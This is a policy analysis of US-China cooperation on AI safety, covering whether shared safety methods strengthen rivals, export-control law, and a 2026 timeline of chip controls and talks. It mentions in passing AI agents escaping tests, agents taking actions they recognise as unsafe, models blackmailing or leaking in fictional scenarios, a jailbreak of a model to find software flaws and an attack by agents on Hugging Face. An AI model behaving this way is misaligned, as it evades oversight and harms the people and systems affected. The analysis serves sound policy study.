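AI companies' direct contacts with Chinese experts are mostly unofficial. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent people to private meetings with Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese side included Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, but not ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the same voluntary safety commitments as the leading American companies. Employees of American and Chinese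 companies have also contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

The companies publish methods that help Chinese developers, even as their leaders warn about Chinese AI. But they are less open to direct contact than their leaders' language suggests, and have no known channel to the engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI who would have to implement a safety method.

### Do their views follow their interests?

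Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that China Daily called Amodei's September proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Some American critics at least partly agree. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the company in the lead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

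Anthropic also has a commercial motive to support chip controls, because controls that held back Chinese models would protect its sales as well as American security. Kumari cites data from the measurement company Larridin suggesting that Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks the company tracks, at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues more broadly that talk of a race with China has served the technology industry. It cites Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who attended Trump's inauguration and the next day bought a full-page advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War". It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who warned of a Chinese victory in an essay against AI safety regulation. The charge fits Andreessen better than Amodei, who asks for more regulation.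 *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block models that fail independent tests.

Amodei replies that his positions have cost Anthropic money. In October 2026, when a critic questioned what the company stood for, he listed support for export controls and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies among its costly decisions. Mowshowitz accepts that the listed decisions were expensive. When Anthropic barred Chinese-owned customers, one of its executives told the Financial Times that the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

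That is good evidence that Anthropic does not simply maximise this year's sales. It is weaker evidence that the company is acting against its own interests, because keeping Chinese customers away also makes its models harder to copy, and Amodei concedes that critics could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Nvidia's commercial interest is clearer, since Huang opposes controls that stop the company from selling its products.

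The companies have not yet had to choose between principle and profit when deciding whether to share research. Amodei says openly that publishing safety work brings Anthropic recruits and sometimes customers, and keeping its best unpublished methods secret protects its lead. No leader has said publicly what he would do in a harder case, where sharing a technique would make Chinese models much safer but reduce his own company's advantage.

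This suspicion has practical effects, whether or not it is fair. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI to everyone cheaply and openly, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the best AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that his post spread widely. Liu is only one researcher, but companies like his would have to adopt any shared safety method, and he might well suspect a hidden motive in one that came from Anthropic.

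In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci thinks Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but that opening a partnership proposal with them leaves less room to negotiate. Amodei could reduce this problem without giving up his support for the controls. Falcucci suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose, as in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei also mentions. An American laboratory would be doing roughly that if it told DeepSeek how its own agents had escaped a test.

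## Whether help with safety strengthens a rival

Some safety techniques would make a rival's AI more capable and others probably wouldn't, but nobody has published measurements of this effect for most of them. Several studies compare models' safety scores with their general ability, but they can't show what would happen if a Chinese laboratory received a particular American method. Even a method that didn't make China's models more capable could harm the United States if it led China to use them for riskier work.

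### How safety work becomes capability work

RAND describes three routes from safety to capability. The most direct is a technique that improves both, such as RLHF. Human raters like answers that are correct and useful as well as harmless, so training a model to please them tends to make it a better product. Bucknall and colleagues call such side effects "capability externalities". Chinese companies already use RLHF, so Washington could no longer withhold it.

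A developer can also repurpose a safety tool. For example, it can train a model to hack by having it attempt the tasks in a hacking test thousands of times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Testers can reduce this danger by keeping the tasks secret. That precaution doesn't work for RLHF, because the part of the method that makes a model safer also makes it more useful.

Finally, safety research can inspire a different project. RAND gives the example of interpretability, the study of how models work inside. In a few cases, its findings have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems. These changes didn't make the systems safer, but they reduced the resources needed, which helps Chinese developers who can't buy the best American chips. This kind of spillover is the hardest to prevent, since researchers rarely know what their findings will inspire. It may also be uncommon,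 and RAND doesn't estimate how many interpretability findings had no such effect.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how closely safety and capability are connected. It examines whether developers could raise their safety scores just by building more capable models, and then present the result as progress on safety.

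They gave 26 chat models 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and one of -100% means that they are reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe.

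The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety test with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from another capability test. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results:

| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
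| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) | Human Jailbreaks | -31% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | -67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | -88% |

Around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. The high figure for MT-Bench fits the point about RLHF, because people prefer answers from more capable models.

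Whether more accurate models appear better calibrated can depend on the measure used. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better. It adds the model's calibration error to a second term, p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated model therefore scores 0.25 if it is right half the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, so higher accuracy can look like better calibration. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

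This study found that more capable models score better on many safety tests, which does not show that safety techniques make models more capable. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general.

The results still help in deciding what to share. Where safety scores rise with capability, Chinese models will probably improve without American help, and research that aims to raise those scores may be ordinary capability research labelled as safety. Where scores fall as models improve, as with weapons knowledge, safety is unlikely to improve on its own, so outside help would be more valuable. A method for removing a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens also takes away an ability rather than adding one, which makes it a better candidate for sharing than RLHF, although the list of what to remove would be sensitive.

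### What later studies found

The 2024 results came from older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models and used 48 of the tests in their main analysis. They partly confirmed the earlier finding. Results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to results on other tests of the same safety property. The relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings were similar for models from before and after October 2024.

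Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither rate simply followed capability. Developers seem to largely decide how cautious a model is.

Desai and colleagues also report that results from tests that use an AI model as the judge tended to agree with each other, even when the tests were meant to measure different things. Any such correlation between safety and capability, or the lack of one, may therefore come partly from how researchers score the tests.

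Evidence about agents is more relevant to the break-ins of 2026, but it is less consistent. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with two exams of general and scientific knowledge. On a scale from -1 to +1, capability correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, at only +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, and at -0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers added newer models, the last two figures rose to +0.34 and -0.16, but the samples were too small to show that the relationship had changed.

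Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers varied in safety even when their capability scores were similar. This is some of the best evidence that developers have something worth sharing, because if safety depended only on capability, equally capable models would be about equally safe. But the study can't show whether the safer developers had better techniques, which they could share, or just put in more effort.

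*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 sets of tests. In several, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. Better instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10%. Instructions are among the easiest safeguards to share, but they may also do the least good. The review also found early evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. If later work confirms this, Chinese developers will need more help with safety as they catch up.

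All these studies compare finished models. None of them gave one developer a technique and measured how much more capable its next model became.

### Safer systems and bolder use

RAND also worries that safety technology could serve as "seatbelts and brakes" that help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", a danger that capability tests would miss. A Chinese commander who doesn't trust an AI system to tell a warship from a ferry will keep it away from missiles. If an American method halved the system's errors, he might let it choose targets even though it would still make the other half.

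Bolder use of AI could make China a stronger military competitor, cause a crisis when an unreliable system fails, or lead to an accident that spreads beyond China. RAND accepts that some non-technical help, such as advice on managing risk, could have the same effect.

Whether help with safety strengthens a rival depends on what was holding the rival back. If a Chinese company planned to release an agent anyway, because its competitors were releasing theirs, a safety method would make that release less dangerous. If only fear of accidents was stopping the company, the method might lead it to release an agent it would otherwise have held back. Commercial developers in a close race are more likely to release anyway, while a cautious army is more likely to be held back only by fear of accidents. This is a reason to be more careful about sharing methods that suit military systems.

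### Permissive action links

American officials faced a similar decision about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had an interest in Soviet weapons having locks.

The United States gave China and Pakistan less help. When the question of helping China came up in the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories had only recently begun to work together, and the United States did not share its locks for nuclear weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but again withheld the locks. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that if Pakistan had more control over the launch of its weapons, it would keep them at higher readiness,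 raising the overall risk.

This is the nuclear version of the bolder-use argument, and it was plausible. Many analysts believed that Pakistan stored its warheads separately from its missiles, which itself protects against unauthorised use. A government with reliable locks might decide that it no longer needed to keep them apart. But the United States never provided the locks, so the case shows only that officials took the danger seriously, not that they were right.

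Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares these decisions in his 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer*. He argues that a shared interest in preventing accidents isn't enough, and that working relationships between technical experts strongly influenced the decisions. Experts who know each other can explain a complicated device with less fear of revealing anything else. RAND makes the same point about China and Pakistan, where circumstances tended to favour sharing but the lack of earlier contact hindered it.

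Ding's explanation is persuasive but hard to separate from others. The early locks were also simpler than later ones, which engineers built more deeply into the weapons. In Pakistan's case, officials also worried about readiness. There are too few cases to tell how much each difference mattered.

Ding's explanation supports RAND's advice to build technical contacts early. In the nuclear field, such contacts are fragile. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020 and covered topics including protection against nuclear terrorism. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped run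 an unofficial meeting at the centre in July 2026. American and Chinese AI experts meet through IDAIS, but their governments have much less experience working together on technical AI issues than on nuclear security.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An engineer can describe a simple permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, without describing the warhead. The country that receives the description gains control over its weapons without making them more powerful. Many AI safety methods, however, are part of the product itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the same parameters that let a model write software or answer questions, so a laboratory can't explain this training in detail without also explaining some of what makes the model capable.

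The American government also owned the locks, so it could decide to share them. Most unpublished AI methods belong to private companies, which compete with the Chinese companies that might receive them. To share one of these methods, the government would have to persuade the owner or pay for the loss.

Knight and Singer would share safeguards that sit outside a model and restrict what it can do. A company that trusts these safeguards may run more agents with less supervision. The method that reveals least about an American model is therefore not always the best one to share.

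### An illustrative calculation

A simple sum brings these considerations together:

**Net benefit to the United States = accident harm avoided − cost of added rival capability − cost of bolder use**

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a Chinese AI system has a 4% chance this year of causing an accident that would do Americans 1,000 units of harm, and that an American method would cut the chance to 2%. Sharing the method would avoid 20 units of expected harm. Suppose it would also make Chinese models slightly more capable, which would do the United States 5 units of harm. If China then trusted the system more and used it 50% more, and accidents rose in proportion, the chance of an accident would rise from 2% to 3%, adding 10 units of expected harm. The United States would still gain 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 units by sharing.

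If China doubled its use of the system instead of increasing it by 50%, the chance of an accident would return to 4%, cancelling the whole safety gain. The United States would lose 5 units because it would still have made its rival more capable. Helping would leave the United States worse off if the increase in use passed 75%.

| | Harm avoided | Added capability | Bolder use | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
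| **First estimate** | 20 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| **China uses the system twice as much** | 20 | 5 | 20 | -5 |
| **The method adds much more capability** | 20 | 20 | 10 | -10 |
| **China would have found the method in six months, but the capability gain lasts** | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last row is relevant to the argument from lead time. If Chinese researchers would soon have found the method themselves, sharing it prevents fewer accidents, but it also does less to encourage bolder use. If the harm from added capability shrank as well, sharing would still have a net benefit, though a smaller one. The net benefit disappears in this example only because the early gain in capability has a lasting effect, as it might if AI were speeding up AI research.

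Matt Sheehan's test, which compares a method's gains in safety and capability, does not account for bolder use. Under the first estimate, the disadvantage from bolder use is twice that from the added capability, so a method could pass Sheehan's test and still be bad to share. The calculation also omits factors such as the trust that sharing might build and the chance that China would ignore the method's safety benefits and use only the part that improves performance.

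### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test for direct dual use by training two copies of the same model with the same data and computing power, using the safety technique on only one of them. If that copy behaved more safely but was no better at programming, science or hacking, the technique would probably do little to strengthen a rival directly. Some researchers already hold the model constant when they compare safety methods, but Ren and colleagues warn that people easily ignore such norms once a test becomes popular.

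American testers could run part of this experiment on Chinese models without telling China anything. A body such as CAISI could download an open-weight Chinese model, apply an American technique and measure how much the model improved. This would address policymakers' question more directly than an experiment on an American model, but wouldn't fully answer it, because a Chinese laboratory might gain more by using the technique from the start of training.

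The experiment would also need a safety test that measures something other than competence. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests checking this by giving a model a different personality while making sure its score on a general knowledge exam stays the same. If its safety score changes, the safety test is probably measuring more than general ability.

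Knowledge exams alone are not enough to measure capability, because they don't test planning or tool use. Researchers should also test more than a handful of models. Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a strong trade-off between two safety tests in their first seven models, with a correlation of -0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models.

A separate team could check whether a hacking test is safe to share by training a model on it and then trying the model on different hacking tasks. Sharing the test would do little to create better hackers if the model improved only on the test itself. If the model also improved on the new tasks, the test would work as a training tool, and its owners should keep it private.

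Researchers cannot test ideas that a finding has not yet inspired. They could instead take the interpretability papers from a particular year, count how many led to more efficient models, and measure how long that took. This would give officials a rough estimate of the usual risk from spillover, though one unusual discovery could matter more than all the others.

Bolder use is even harder to measure because it depends on people's decisions. Companies' product announcements might show whether developers gave their agents more access or less supervision after adopting a published safeguard. Armies rarely announce such changes, so estimates of the harm from bolder use of military systems would remain mostly guesswork.

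## How positions changed as export controls tightened

The US government offered China more kinds of sharing in late 2026, while tightening its export controls, than in 2025, when it relaxed several of them. Tighter controls therefore do not always reduce cooperation. The law also allows more sharing of safety research than one would expect from the political argument, because it mainly restricts chips and secrets, and much safety research is public.

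### What the law covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and "technology", meaning information, such as a blueprint, that is needed to develop, produce or use something. Whether an item subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on its destination, recipient and use.

BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* says that nobody needs a licence to share published information, apart from some encryption code. The exemption extends to fundamental research, which BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Requiring a licence for information that anyone can read would protect very little.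 President Reagan also made it policy in 1985 to leave fundamental research unrestricted where possible, reasoning that American science depends on the free exchange of ideas.

Sharing unpublished knowledge can count as an export even within the United States. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is "deemed" to have exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This can happen through a conversation or by letting the person look at equipment that reveals how it works.

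The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to that country, and the rule does not apply to foreigners with American permanent residency. Each application covers one person and must explain the work in detail, since BIS does not accept "for research purposes" as a description. Its policy is to approve an application if the company accepts its conditions and it sees no unacceptable risk that the knowledge will reach unauthorised users. A company with several Chinese citizens on its safety team could therefore face a lot of paperwork before the team can discuss a controlled technique.

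### A paper, a secret method and a joint test

An American can post an alignment paper online without an export licence, even if engineers at a company on the Entity List read it. She also needs no licence to send the manuscript to a foreign co-author or a conference organiser if she intends to publish it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018).

If a researcher's employer removes one step from a paper to keep it secret, that step becomes subject to the regulations, while the rest stays covered by the exemption. The exemption covers only what the research produces, so if an AI company lent a university its private training code for a safety study, the code would still be subject to the regulations even though the findings were not. Government scientists, including those at CAISI, can use the exemption once their agency has cleared the work for publication.

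An unpublished training method is harder to classify. Suppose a company has a way of training agents not to break out of their tests and keeps it secret. The method is subject to the regulations, but the Commerce Control List does not appear to have a general entry for alignment methods, so whether the company needs a licence would depend largely on the recipient. It might not need one to explain the method to a professor at an unlisted Chinese university with no military links, but it would need one to tell Z.ai, because the restrictions on Z.ai cover everything subject to the regulations.

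If Chinese testers in a joint test of a closed American model only send prompts and read the answers, the traditional view is that nobody has exported anything. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014 that treat remote use of software this way, provided that the user receives no source code or technology. If the Americans also explained an unpublished method of drawing out the model's abilities, that would again raise the questions about secret methods. Giving the Chinese testers a copy of the model would much more clearly be an export.

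In June 2026 the Commerce Department departed from the traditional view by treating access to two Anthropic models as an export. It dropped the requirement within three weeks, but American companies could no longer be confident that they could invite Chinese testers to try their best models without permission.

### Controls and positions side by side

Readers can compare the Commerce Department's main measures since 2023, and one formal accusation, with what the US and Chinese governments were doing about AI safety at about the same time.

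| Date | American measure | Direction | Talks and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **17 October 2023** | Extends chip controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800, which the company had designed to stay within the previous limits | Tighter | China signs the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later, and Biden and Xi agree on AI talks in mid-November |
| **2 December 2024** | Restricts advanced memory chips and more chipmaking equipment, and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List | Tighter | Biden and Xi had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons 16 days earlier, but the science agreement renewed that month leaves out AI |
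| **January 2025** | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would control chips worldwide and the weights of the most advanced closed models, and puts Zhipu on the Entity List | Tighter | Biden leaves office without a second round of AI talks |
| **March 2025** | Puts the Beijing Academy of AI on the Entity List | Tighter | Trump's administration holds no AI safety talks with China |
| **May 2025** | Announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser | Still no talks |
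| **April to July 2025** | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, then agrees to allow sales | Tighter, then looser | Trump's AI Action Plan proposes no safety talks with China |
| **December 2025** | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser | Trump and Xi discuss an AI dialogue five months later |
| **12 to 30 June 2026** | Bars foreigners from using two Anthropic models, then lifts the limit | Tighter, then looser | Bessent argues for talks from a position of strength |
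| **8 September 2026** | Three agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | An accusation, not a control | Washington proposes incident notices within two weeks |
| **16 November 2026** | Restricts China's remote use of advanced chips | Tighter | Bessent had offered to exchange testing practices six days earlier |

Until 2026 only the Diffusion Rule applied export controls directly to AI models. The rule would have required a licence to send the weights (learned parameters) of the most advanced closed models abroad, so it would have covered a joint test in which each side held a copy of the other's system. It did not apply to open-weight models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it, including its control on weights, in November 2026.

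Approving H200 sales loosened US policy more than it changed what Chinese companies bought. The H200 was the best Nvidia chip they could obtain under licence in November 2026, but Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to develop its own chips, according to Udinmwen. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump still wanted to withhold the most sophisticated chips while letting American companies sell less advanced ones, The Straits Times reported.

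### When foreigners lost access to two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

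The order came after an American company reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

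The British AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The June order made no exception for allies, so it would have covered British testers as well as Chinese ones. On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, including the partners' foreign employees, from the limit on Mythos 5.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. It wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but did not concede in that wording that it had lacked the power to require one. Mayer Brown doubts that the department had this power over remote access, partly because Congress was still considering a bill to grant it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued.

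If Commerce used the same power again, it could immediately stop a joint test with China. Anyone designing such a test would be wise to get written permission first, even if the traditional view suggests they don't need it.

### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless".

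The quarrel did not stop official talks, since Washington still proposed incident notices to Beijing within two weeks. It probably did more damage to the prospects for joint testing. To distil a model, a company sends it huge numbers of prompts and records the answers. Testing a model for dangerous abilities involves much the same process on a smaller scale, so an American laboratory that believed DeepSeek was copying its models would be unlikely to want DeepSeek's engineers to test them.

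In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. It had also recently sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry demanded an end to the restrictions but, in the same statement, said it hoped Washington would "make good use of" the AI dialogue.

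### The remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule closes a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) says remote computing must not become a way around the existing restrictions. BIS dates its announcement 15 November, although most reports give the 16th.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For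 Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content. Safety research has no such exception. Most evaluations would need far fewer than 750 chips, but a Chinese laboratory that wanted to repeat a large training run with a new safety method could find it harder to rent the computing power. Officials could exempt this work, but they would have to check that the laboratory was not using the chips to build a better model.

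The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent company. BIS regards these countries as more likely than others to let chips reach China. Singapore has done more than any other American partner to bring Chinese and Western safety researchers together. The rule does not stop it from hosting them, but companies there now face closer checks on their links to China.

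### Safety partners on the Entity List

The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu had signed the Seoul safety commitments eight months earlier, and its chief executive had signed the IDAIS statement on red lines before that.

Commerce also listed the Beijing Academy of AI in late March 2025, a year after the academy hosted the meeting that produced those red lines. It accused a group of organisations that included the academy of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users with close ties to China's military. In both listings, Commerce cited the organisations' other activities, not their safety work, and the notices give too little evidence for outsiders to judge whether it was right.

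An American scientist can still read the academy's papers, discuss published research with its staff and publish her own findings for them to use. She would need a licence to give them an unpublished technique or private code that is subject to the regulations. The listings did not stop CAISI from assessing one of Z.ai's open models in 2026.

American funders have given the Entity List much wider effects than its licensing requirements, treating it more like a list of organisations to avoid. Export law allows an American to write a public paper with the academy, but the National Science Foundation will not fund the work.

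There is no public record of a safety meeting being cancelled because of either listing. IDAIS met in Shanghai four months after the academy's listing, with two Shanghai institutions as its Chinese partners. The academy was absent, perhaps because of the listing or because the meeting had changed cities. It is more likely that the listings kept people from proposing projects because they expected lawyers or funders to object, which would leave no record.

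### Did controls crowd out sharing?

Offers to share mostly did not shrink when Washington tightened its export controls or grow when it loosened them, so the timing is weak evidence that controls crowded out cooperation. In 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule and allowed sales of better chips, but it proposed no safety talks. In the autumn of 2026 it accused Chinese companies of copying, banned Chinese AI from civilian agencies and restricted rented chips. During the same months it offered incident notices and an exchange of testing practices.

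The last weeks of the period are better explained by the chip dispute crowding out safety talks. On 17 November, Bloomberg reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, carried by The Straits Times, that officials were expected to hold their first dialogue on AI safety and that the chip dispute might affect it. There is no public evidence that a separate session took place that month. The new chip rule may have been the reason, but the two governments could also have failed to organise the session in time.

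The Entity Listings are better evidence of crowding out, because they make it harder to share unpublished work with two organisations that had taken part in safety efforts. But neither administration had offered to share such work with China, so the listings did not end an existing programme.

### Did controls make talks politically possible?

A president who restricts China's access to chips is harder to accuse of weakness when he sends officials to discuss AI risk with Beijing. Biden's government tightened the chip rules two weeks before the Bletchley summit and ruled out bargaining over them at the Geneva talks. In 2026 Trump had a similar reason to look tough. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Democrats were signalling that they would press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress took office in January 2027.

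The Treasury now works on both export controls and the AI talks with China. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI talks, and he offered China an exchange of testing practices less than a week before the rule appeared. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a publication notice scheduled the rule to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

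This explanation still depends heavily on timing, which doesn't always fit. Biden's December 2024 rule came after his agreement with Xi on nuclear weapons, so the rule can't have helped bring about the agreement. Trump's most recent major decision on chips before he and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in May 2026 was to allow H200 sales.

The November rule also had a separate cause, Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia earlier that month. Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, left in a scandal linked to a company under scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling. Beijing had expected tougher controls since his resignation, according to Bloomberg. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. Political cover is a plausible reason for keeping the controls during talks, but it explains less well why particular controls appeared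 when they did.

### Did incidents and new capabilities drive both?

Dangerous AI systems could lead a government both to restrict exports and to talk to its rival. This fits the events of June and July 2026. A reported way around a model's safeguards led to the limit on Anthropic's models, and the break-in at Hugging Face a month later gave Washington a reason to propose incident notices. Both responses concerned AI systems' growing ability to attack computers.

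Chip policy fits this pattern less well. Models became much more capable during 2025, yet the administration loosened its chip rules. China's commerce ministry was objecting to an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry by 4 June 2026, before either event, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). BIS said the remote-access rule was needed to protect existing restrictions and did not mention an accident.

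Incidents therefore explain what Washington offered to share in 2026 better than they explain its chip controls, which came mainly from older worries about China's computing power and military. Political cover helps explain why talks could continue alongside the controls, and crowding out describes the obstacles to working with listed organisations. There are too few events for the dates alone to show how much each factor contributed.

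### Are controls and safety separate subjects?

China's government argues that they are not. Its commerce ministry said on 17 November that the remote-access rule would "deviate from the important consensus" between Trump and Xi, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem in the competition over AI. A new restriction three days before a summit probably strengthens that view.

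Bessent gave the American reply on CNBC on 20 November. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, he was asked how Washington could work with China to limit military AI while trying to win the race. He called these "two very different" matters, saying that the United States had to stay ahead but that an agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

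The United States can refuse to sell chips to China and still warn Beijing that an American AI agent is out of control. The warning would be useful whatever China thought of the refusal. But trust matters more for an exchange of testing practices, because each side has to believe that the other is describing what it really does.

Bessent's reply also conflicts with his argument in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. If so, controls that protect the American lead are part of the reason for the talks, and Beijing is right to link the two. In the CNBC interview he said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, which overlooks the attack on Hugging Face by agents built with OpenAI's models.

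China has so far kept AI safety partly separate from chip controls in practice. Three days after the new rule appeared, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks (Global Times, 2026). In its statement, the ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures over chips but did not threaten to leave the AI dialogue. China also has other ways to retaliate, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.
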